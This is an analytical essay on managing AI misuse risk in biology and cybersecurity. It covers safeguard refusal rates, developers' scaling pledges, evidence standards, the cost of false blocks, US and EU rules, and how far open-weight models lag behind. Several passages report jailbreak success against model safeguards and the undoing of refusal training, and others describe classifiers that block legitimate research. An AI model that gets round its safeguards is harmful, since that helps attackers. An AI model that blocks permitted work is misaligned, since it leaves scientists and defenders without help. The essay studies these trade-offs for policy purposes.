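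After that, the company had to show that its safeguards were good enough. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get round its restrictions, compared with 59% for its predecessor, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths, to 8.5%. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of twenty would succeed 83% of the time. The other precautions therefore matter more than you would think from the refusal rate alone, especially monitoring that follows risky users across several conversations. OpenAI also limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and planned to give defenders wider access later.

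OpenAI has since made the burden of proof more formal. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and again before release. OpenAI held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet these standards.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

A classifier is a modest precaution compared with not building the model. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic also pledged to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. It dropped this pledge in a new version published on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, an executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

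This is an argument about displacement. Suppose Anthropic withholds a model, and 90% of the attackers who would have used it switch to a rival's model that helps them 90% as much. Withholding the model then has only 19% of the benefit it would have if no attackers switched. Anthropic added that the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, while careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research.

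Another reason was that the strongest safeguards in the company's old policy might be impossible to achieve alone, because RAND had judged security against the most capable states "currently not possible". Government action on AI safety had also been slow. And the company was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describe a further problem that I find the most persuasive.

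Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a costly pause. Schelling's watchman has the same incentive to stay silent, because he expects a reprimand for a needless call.

The displacement argument's weakness is that every leading developer can use it. If each goes ahead because the others would, none pauses, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Williams and Freund also point out that a pause would have credibly shown that Anthropic thought the danger was serious. They doubt that a report admitting unacceptable risk would provoke the same reaction as a pause if the company released the model anyway.

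They add that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. They first reacted negatively to the change, but came to prefer honesty about these limits to a promise the company probably would not have kept.

Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections whatever its competitors do. It also promises to delay an extremely capable model when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or when competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. If it justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that the model would add little to existing risk, its board and a separate oversight trust must approve. But the company itself judges whether it has a lead, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

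Both companies have slowed down since then without a binding pledge. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay that no incident had prompted. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next leading model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) instead describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap is three months, six weeks is nearly half of it. A company can evidently pause briefly on its own, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test of Anthropic's argument.

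### How much evidence a restriction needs

A law binds companies that disagree with it, so governments have more reason than developers to ask for evidence first. In 2025, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers argued in the journal Science that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence rather than hype, and that this evidence should concern marginal risk. They wanted governments to help produce it, for example by making companies disclose more about their safety practices and by protecting outside researchers who test models.

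Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had warned earlier that year, in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to ignore some risks. They compared calls for more evidence to the tactics of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They argued that the first aim of regulation should be to learn more about the risks, and listed 15 ways to do so.

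Like tobacco companies, AI developers hold much of the evidence about their own products, which is a good reason to be suspicious when they ask for proof. The comparison is less useful for judging how large the danger is, because researchers could count deaths from smoking, which they can't do for a biological attack that hasn't happened.

Both groups want governments to make companies reveal more, and they differ mainly over what to do in the meantime. If governments wait for a trial to prove uplift, they may wait indefinitely, because trials lag behind the models. But if they act whenever nobody can rule out a danger, they will restrict every advanced model, since quick tests can no longer show that any of them is safe.

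The standard of evidence should therefore depend on how burdensome the restriction is and how easily the government could withdraw it. A duty to report test results imposes little burden and produces evidence, so a plausible mechanism for harm is enough to justify it. A ban on a class of models could be far more burdensome and might outlast the reasons for it, so it needs better evidence of marginal risk. The two standards can work together. Anthropic, for example, adopted its classifiers without proof that the model was dangerous, but aimed them only at help that adds to what people could do without such models.

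### What false alarms cost

Classifiers will block some legitimate scientists. Anthropic calls such errors inevitable, though it expected them to affect only a narrow range of requests. Even an accurate classifier will mostly block innocent people, because so few users are planning an attack. Suppose users have 10 million conversations about biology a week, and 100 of those are with would-be attackers. A classifier that blocks 95% of the attackers' conversations and 0.5% of the rest will block 95 conversations with attackers and about 50,000 with other people.

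A blocked request usually does much less harm than a wrongful arrest. If each of the 50,000 users loses 20 minutes and an hour of their time is worth $60, the classifier costs about $1 million a week, or $52 million a year. If it halves the risk of an epidemic that would cause $1 trillion in damage, it breaks even when the yearly chance of that epidemic is about 0.01%, well below most of the experts' forecasts for human-caused epidemics. If the classifier delayed vaccine research, the loss would be much larger than the scientists' wasted time, and the balance could change.

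In cybersecurity, a false alarm can leave people less safe. OpenAI admits that Astra's safety checks can stop legitimate work, including defensive work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that they may even interrupt tasks unrelated to security. If a hospital's engineers can't use the model to find a flaw, the flaw stays open to an attacker who finds it some other way. This is what Stern and Wiener call a countervailing risk, and it grows as attackers get access to comparable models.

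Developers try to block fewer legitimate requests by giving trusted users more access. According to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), Anthropic sells two versions of the same underlying model, Fable, which has classifiers that block high-risk requests about biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos, which lacks some of those classifiers. This approach helps many legitimate users, but it depends on choosing well whom to trust. If the FBI was right about the anthrax letters, the attacker was a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, and almost any vetting system would have approved him.

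It also moves the burden of proof from the developer to the user. When Anthropic introduced its exemptions in 2025, it offered them to organisations that had an established relationship with it and had passed checks on their legitimacy and security. A large drug company can meet such conditions more easily than a new laboratory in a poor country. A few private companies then decide who may do certain kinds of research with the best tools, while their own staff may face fewer limits. Anthropic recognises part of this danger and recommends that, for models that could automate AI research, the whole industry adopt controls strict enough to stop even a company's chief executive from misusing them.

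Precautions can strengthen the largest firms. A developer that has to use an extra 20% of its computing power for monitoring needs more money to compete, and may also need security staff and outside testers. Anthropic therefore recommends that governments spare smaller developers unnecessary work when deciding who must provide a safety analysis. But exempting companies based only on size would be a mistake if a small company could build an equally dangerous model.

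### What the laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the developer sets capability thresholds, tests its models against them and decides on safeguards. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes information already available elsewhere in a similar form, so its definition includes a kind of marginal-risk test.

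New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The version the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version relies on disclosure instead. Both state laws mostly require a developer to explain its precautions and follow them. A developer with a weak framework can still comply with the law as long as it describes the framework honestly.

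The EU's code of practice is more demanding. It is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act, and it covers the risk that AI will help people with biological and chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Developers who sign must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, add a safety margin for errors in their tests, and go ahead with a model only if the remaining risk is acceptable. This places the burden of proof on the developer. The code also endorses the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet assess fully.

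None of these three sets of rules requires a developer to estimate the harm its safeguards might do, such as preventing research or keeping defenders from finding software flaws. The EU code comes closest, because it calls for measures in proportion to the risk. Anthropic's policy requires the company to explain whether a model's benefits justify its risks, which helps in deciding whether to release the model but not whether a particular safeguard is worth having.

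Amodei's proposals of November 2026 would go further than the state laws. He wants compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, and regulators who can block a model's release, training or use inside a company. An earlier draft of a federal bill leaked from Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

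The missing estimate of the losses from restrictions matters more if a regulator can block models. People will blame the regulator if an attacker uses a model it approved, but probably not if a treatment arrives two years late because it blocked a model. The regulator will therefore tend to be too cautious, as Israeli analysts were after 1973. Lawmakers could correct for this by making it publish an estimate of the losses each restriction would cause, along with the risk the restriction is meant to reduce.

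### When to relax a precaution

Anthropic and OpenAI have both said that they may adjust their safeguards, but a safeguard can be easier to add than to remove. Years without an attack would be little evidence of whether it was still needed.

A laboratory trial with current models could provide better evidence, but a result of "no significant difference" would not be enough. Researchers should ask whether the safeguard would still be worth the burden it imposes if the true effect were at the top of the plausible range. In the trial with 153 novices, the top of that range was too high to justify removing a safeguard that imposes little burden.

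A developer might also relax a safeguard because attackers can get the same help elsewhere, for instance from an unrestricted open-weight model. This is a good reason only if the other model is as useful to attackers. A rival's promise to release such a model next year is not enough, and neither is a higher score on a written test. If the help is freely available, the money spent on the safeguard would do more good in defences that work whichever model the attacker uses.

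A third kind of evidence is that the safeguard itself works poorly. A classifier that blocks thousands of scientists but that attackers can easily bypass does a lot of harm and reduces the risk only slightly. The developer should try to repair it first, because its failure isn't evidence of whether the model is dangerous.

Developers could collect much of this evidence by relaxing safeguards gradually. For a random sample of vetted laboratories, a classifier could flag conversations instead of blocking them, and independent experts could review the flagged ones. If they read 3,000 and found none that would have helped an attacker, they could be 95% confident that the true share among such users was below about 0.1%. The developer could then exempt similar laboratories and restore the classifier if the results changed. It should not exempt the general public on this evidence, because an attacker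 is more likely to be among unvetted users.

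## Whether to restrict dangerous AI capabilities or prepare society for them

A safeguard on one AI model protects people only if attackers can't get nearly the same help from another. Suppose an attacker has a 4% chance of success without AI, 10% with the best unguarded model, and 12% with the best model overall if its safeguards fail. If those safeguards work perfectly, he switches to the unguarded model and his chance falls only to 10%. His chance would still be 10% if nineteen of twenty developers had perfect safeguards and the twentieth had released that unguarded model.

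Attackers blocked by a guarded model can switch to an unguarded one, just as hostage-takers switched from aircraft to other targets. Guarding a model therefore protects only while unguarded models are less capable and not yet good enough for the attacker's plan. This means that restricting a dangerous capability only delays attackers. The alternative is to prepare society for attackers who have the capability, and the two policies can also work together.

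### How long the lead lasts

The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, by an average of four months since January. Epoch's index combines many tests of ability. For hacking alone, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

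The gap has not shrunk steadily. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of three months in October 2025, a month less than the later estimate. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. AISI and Epoch use different tests, so these figures don't show whether the cyber lag grew after July.

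A single model can also change the lag suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking ability. In a post for Anthropic, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) argued that an open-weight model with similar strengths, GLM-5.3, had arrived within about five months. Barry's figure suggests that GLM-5.3 had not fully caught up, because Mythos Preview did not exist six or seven months before GLM-5.3's release in August.

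The gap also depends on the task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber* reports that Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model at hacking when the British and American institutes tested it together, but that it remained far behind the leading American models and could not complete the hardest tasks. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public tests show, so a four-month lag could be closer to eight months.

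None of these estimates measures the lag in help with biological weapons, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

### What a four-month lead can buy

Suppose it takes a year to protect a country's hospitals against a new kind of cyberattack. If attackers get the capability four months after the work begins, defenders will have had a third of the time they need.

How much a four-month lead helps depends on whether a partly built defence is useful. If the defence doesn't work until it is finished, the hospitals are exposed for eight months instead of twelve, so the lead removes a third of the exposure. If hospitals become safe one by one at a steady rate, a third are already safe when the attackers arrive. The remaining exposure equals that of leaving every hospital unprotected for 2.7 months, compared with six months without the lead, so the lead removes more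 than half of the exposure.

The work has to start as soon as the lead begins. If officials spend three months deciding what to do, only a twelfth of the job will be finished before the attackers arrive. Officials could start earlier if tests or forecasts show what the next models will be able to do.

### Adaptation buffers

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, centres on what she calls an "adaptation buffer". This is a limited time in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

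She distinguishes between policies aimed at the most advanced models and policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Training the most advanced model keeps getting more expensive, so a government can watch the few companies able to do it. But the cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of leading models within a year or less. To keep a fixed capability away from everyone, a government would eventually have to watch ordinary computers.

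Toner compares this to a world in which building a nuclear weapon takes less and less uranium. Inspectors could start with mines and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to monitor anyone with enough soil. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes the related point that nobody can monitor users or enforce safeguards when models run on local machines.

Toner still supports limited delays because they lengthen the buffer, but she objects to making permanent denial the goal. She accepts that the buffer may be too short, or that someone may find a way to make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Her approach would then fail, but so would restricting the next model, because attackers would already have the one they needed.

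### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in preferring preparation. They recommended resilience as the main approach to catastrophic AI risks in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and defended this view in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), both published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "resilience" more broadly than Wildavsky did, to include preventing attacks by controlling materials as well as recovering from attacks.

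Their main argument is that restricting AI relies on a single barrier. If a technical advance makes capable models much cheaper to train, that barrier fails everywhere at once, leaving a society that relied on it with few others. Keeping the barrier in place could also require licences for AI models, limits on open-weight releases and perhaps control over research. They ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop.

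Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the internet became safer because companies paid researchers to report flaws, improved their browsers and repaired software faster, not because anyone restricted access to computers. Defenders also adopted automated tools for finding flaws, though attackers could download the same tools. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

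The history is good evidence that defenders can adapt to new hacking tools. It is weaker evidence about biological attacks, where a painful transition could mean an epidemic, and it does not show that governments will pay for preparation in time. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves explain why governments often don't. Resilience needs money, laws and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict a few companies by executive order. A fair comparison would therefore be between the restrictions governments are likely to impose and the preparation they are likely to carry out, both of which would probably fall short of their supporters' plans.

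*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limiting capabilities. This seems right, because the delay gained by limiting capabilities is most valuable when somebody uses it to prepare.

### When delay is worth having anyway

A delay can save lives even if nobody prepares. Suppose that wide access to a model would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic that killed a million people by 0.3 percentage points. That is an average of 3,000 more deaths a year, so withholding the model for four months would save an average of 1,000 lives. A defence that halved the added risk would save an average of 1,500 lives a year once it was in place. The defence would save more lives in the long run, but if it takes three years to build, the delay may be the only protection available at first.

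The case for restriction is strongest when defences will take a long time to put in place and the harm would be irreversible. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its parameters later, so restriction preserves an option of the kind that Sunstein recommends paying for.

A delay is worth little if a rival releases an equally capable model the following week. Chinese companies released GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so a law that applied only to American developers would not have stopped either release. A useful delay requires either a real technical lead or an agreement that includes the developers close behind. It should also end on a set date or under a stated condition, which would partly address Kapoor and Narayanan's worry that restrictions will keep expanding.

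### What each barrier stops

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* divides adaptation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against the initial harm and remedying later effects. Restrictions on a model act before all three. An attacker may respond differently to each barrier.

| Barrier | What it stops | How an attacker may respond |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the model | Dangerous help from that model | Use an unguarded model |
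| Checks on users | Strangers using the most capable version | Pose as a trusted user, or be one |
| Early access for defenders | Attacks through flaws that defenders fix in time | Look for flaws they missed |
| Software patching | Attacks through known flaws | Strike before users install the update |
| Screening of DNA orders | Purchases of dangerous genetic material | Look for a seller that does not screen |
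| Disease surveillance | Spread that nobody has noticed | Choose a disease the tests do not cover |
| Protective equipment | Infection, whatever the pathogen, if it spreads through the air | Choose another kind of weapon |

**Safeguards and checks on users.** Safeguards vary greatly between models. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic was comparing its own product with a competitor's, but AISI also found that safeguards hardly impeded its tests of two earlier open-weight models. Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse requests, but people who have the parameters can often reverse that training.

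OpenAI's Daybreak programme checks the identities of security professionals and gives them more access than the public. In November 2026 it added further identity and account-security requirements for its most capable hacking model, GPT-6 Cyber, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. OpenAI has reported thousands of participants, but not how many attackers the checks kept out. Some researchers complained that the limits in one tier of the programme put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models.

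**Early access for defenders.** Anthropic at first gave only trusted defenders access to Mythos Preview, through a programme called Project Glasswing. These defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before comparable open-weight models appeared. OpenAI said its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser and to build working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that 588 of the Linux flaws were previously unknown.

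These numbers show that early access lets defenders find many flaws, but they do not measure how many attacks it prevented. Attackers might never have found most of the flaws, and finding a flaw does not fix it. The Vanguard USA reports that the software's owners had patched all the flaws, but The Indian Express mentions only that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes for Firefox and that OpenAI had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings.

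Cost does not seem to be the main obstacle. The Linux search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per flaw, and one repair can protect every user who installs it.

Most cyberattacks use known flaws that organisations have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Patching takes time because organisations often have to test an update first, and many updates require them to shut a system down temporarily.

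Publishing a repair can also help attackers, because it reveals where the flaw was. In a test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview studied 18 recent Firefox repairs and built 8 working attacks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) then showed that attackers no longer needed a restricted model. GLM-5.3 used published repairs that had not yet reached users to attack all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the whole Firefox project cost over $100,000. A similar effort against Google's Chrome browser failed.

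Real attackers are also moving quickly. Digital Today reports attacks on two software tools about 10 and 20 hours after the flaws became public.

Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If a repair becomes public at a random time and reaches users with the next weekly update, an attacker who needs two days to exploit the flaw will be ready before the update about 71% of the time, and one who needs 12 hours about 93% of the time. Giving defenders early access can therefore backfire if they publish thousands of repairs faster than users can install them. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship, and shipping them sooner.

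AI could also speed up software repair. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) imagines organisations using AI to find and patch flaws in the software they use without waiting for the vendor. This would help hospitals that now wait weeks for an update, but a hasty patch could break a system that patients depend on.

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each request with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. In a 2025 study in Science, Bruce Wittmann and co-authors used AI to redesign harmful proteins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new versions. After an update, the software caught about 97% of those that the researchers thought most likely to work. They did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have been dangerous.

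The study shows that AI can weaken a barrier outside the model and that defenders can repair it. But it tested screening software, not whether every seller uses it. Even if nine sellers in ten screen perfectly, an attacker can buy from the tenth, just as an attacker can use the one unguarded AI model. American rules issued in 2024 required federally funded buyers to use sellers that screen, but left other buyers free to go elsewhere. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace those rules. Legally requiring every seller to screen would close more of the gap, especially if other countries did the same.

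Early detection matters because epidemics grow quickly. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier means responding to an eighth as many cases. In 2022, British scientists found poliovirus in London's sewage before any case of paralysis, and health officials offered children aged one to nine an additional vaccine dose. This worked for a known virus with an existing vaccine, but a new pathogen would require broader testing, and officials would have fewer ways to respond.

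Protective equipment works against many pathogens, including ones that nobody has predicted. A standard N95 respirator must filter at least 95% of test particles, but trials among health workers have not shown a clear advantage over surgical masks against influenza, perhaps partly because people do not wear respirators all the time. Equipment also has to be stockpiled before it is needed, as the American shortage of respirators during Covid-19 showed.

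### Why biology and cyber need different mixes

A software company can write a repair in days and copy it to millions of computers at almost no cost. Developing a vaccine takes much longer. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed exceptionally fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, and health workers then had to give the doses to people one by one. A four-month lead is many times longer than a browser's update cycle but less than half the time those vaccines took.

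Defenders against cyberattacks can also use a new model to find and fix flaws in their own software before an attacker sees them. Biologists can't fix the human body's weaknesses this way, and an attacker can avoid any disease that already has a vaccine.

Biological attackers have a disadvantage too, because they need materials, equipment and months of laboratory work. Each step gives the authorities a chance to stop them. The authorities would not have these chances against an AI system that writes and launches a cyberattack in a day. This is a reason to control materials, since those controls continue to work after an AI model has spread.

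For most software, the best mix is probably a short restriction, early access for defenders and much faster patching. For biology, developers have reason to keep safeguards for longer and to be more careful about releasing parameters, while governments improve DNA screening, surveillance and general medical defences. Power stations and hospitals fall between the two. Their operators may need years to replace old equipment, so they need backups and practice running without computers.

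### What evidence would settle the choice

The events of late 2026 provide an early test of this question for cyberattacks. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open-weight models, had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview's parameters had become public in April. The release of GLM-5.3 seemed to support his view at first, since there was little public sign of additional harm more than a month later. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures then followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it.

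Disclosures also increase when defenders find and repair more flaws, so they do not settle the question. Better measures are how many flaws attackers use before a repair reaches users, how long essential services stay down and how much money people lose. If these rise sharply after each capable open-weight release and stay high, Lambert was wrong and longer delays are worth more, but if they rise briefly and then fall as defenders catch up, preparation is working.

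Developers could better measure the benefit of early access by randomly choosing which qualified hospitals and utilities get a model a few months before the others. If the first group suffered fewer successful attacks after a comparable open-weight model appeared, the difference would show how much the head start helped. Developers currently select the participants in their early-access programmes, and those participants may have had better security to begin with.

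For biology, the most useful missing number is how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Researchers could measure this by repeating laboratory trials that compare new closed models with the best open-weight ones. Restriction achieves little if the lag is close to zero, but if it is two years, restriction gives society enough time to improve DNA screening and build some medical defences.

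Governments that delay a dangerous AI capability also need to know whether anyone is using the time to prepare. Every few months, they could publish the share of DNA sellers that screen their orders, the share of hospitals that install urgent patches within a week, and the number of usable respirators in storage. If the share of hospitals that patch within a week rises from 40% to 60% during a four-month delay, the rest would take another eight months at that rate, and a longer delay would have a clear purpose. If the share is still 40%, another four months would only postpone the danger unless the government first fixes whatever is keeping hospitals from patching faster.
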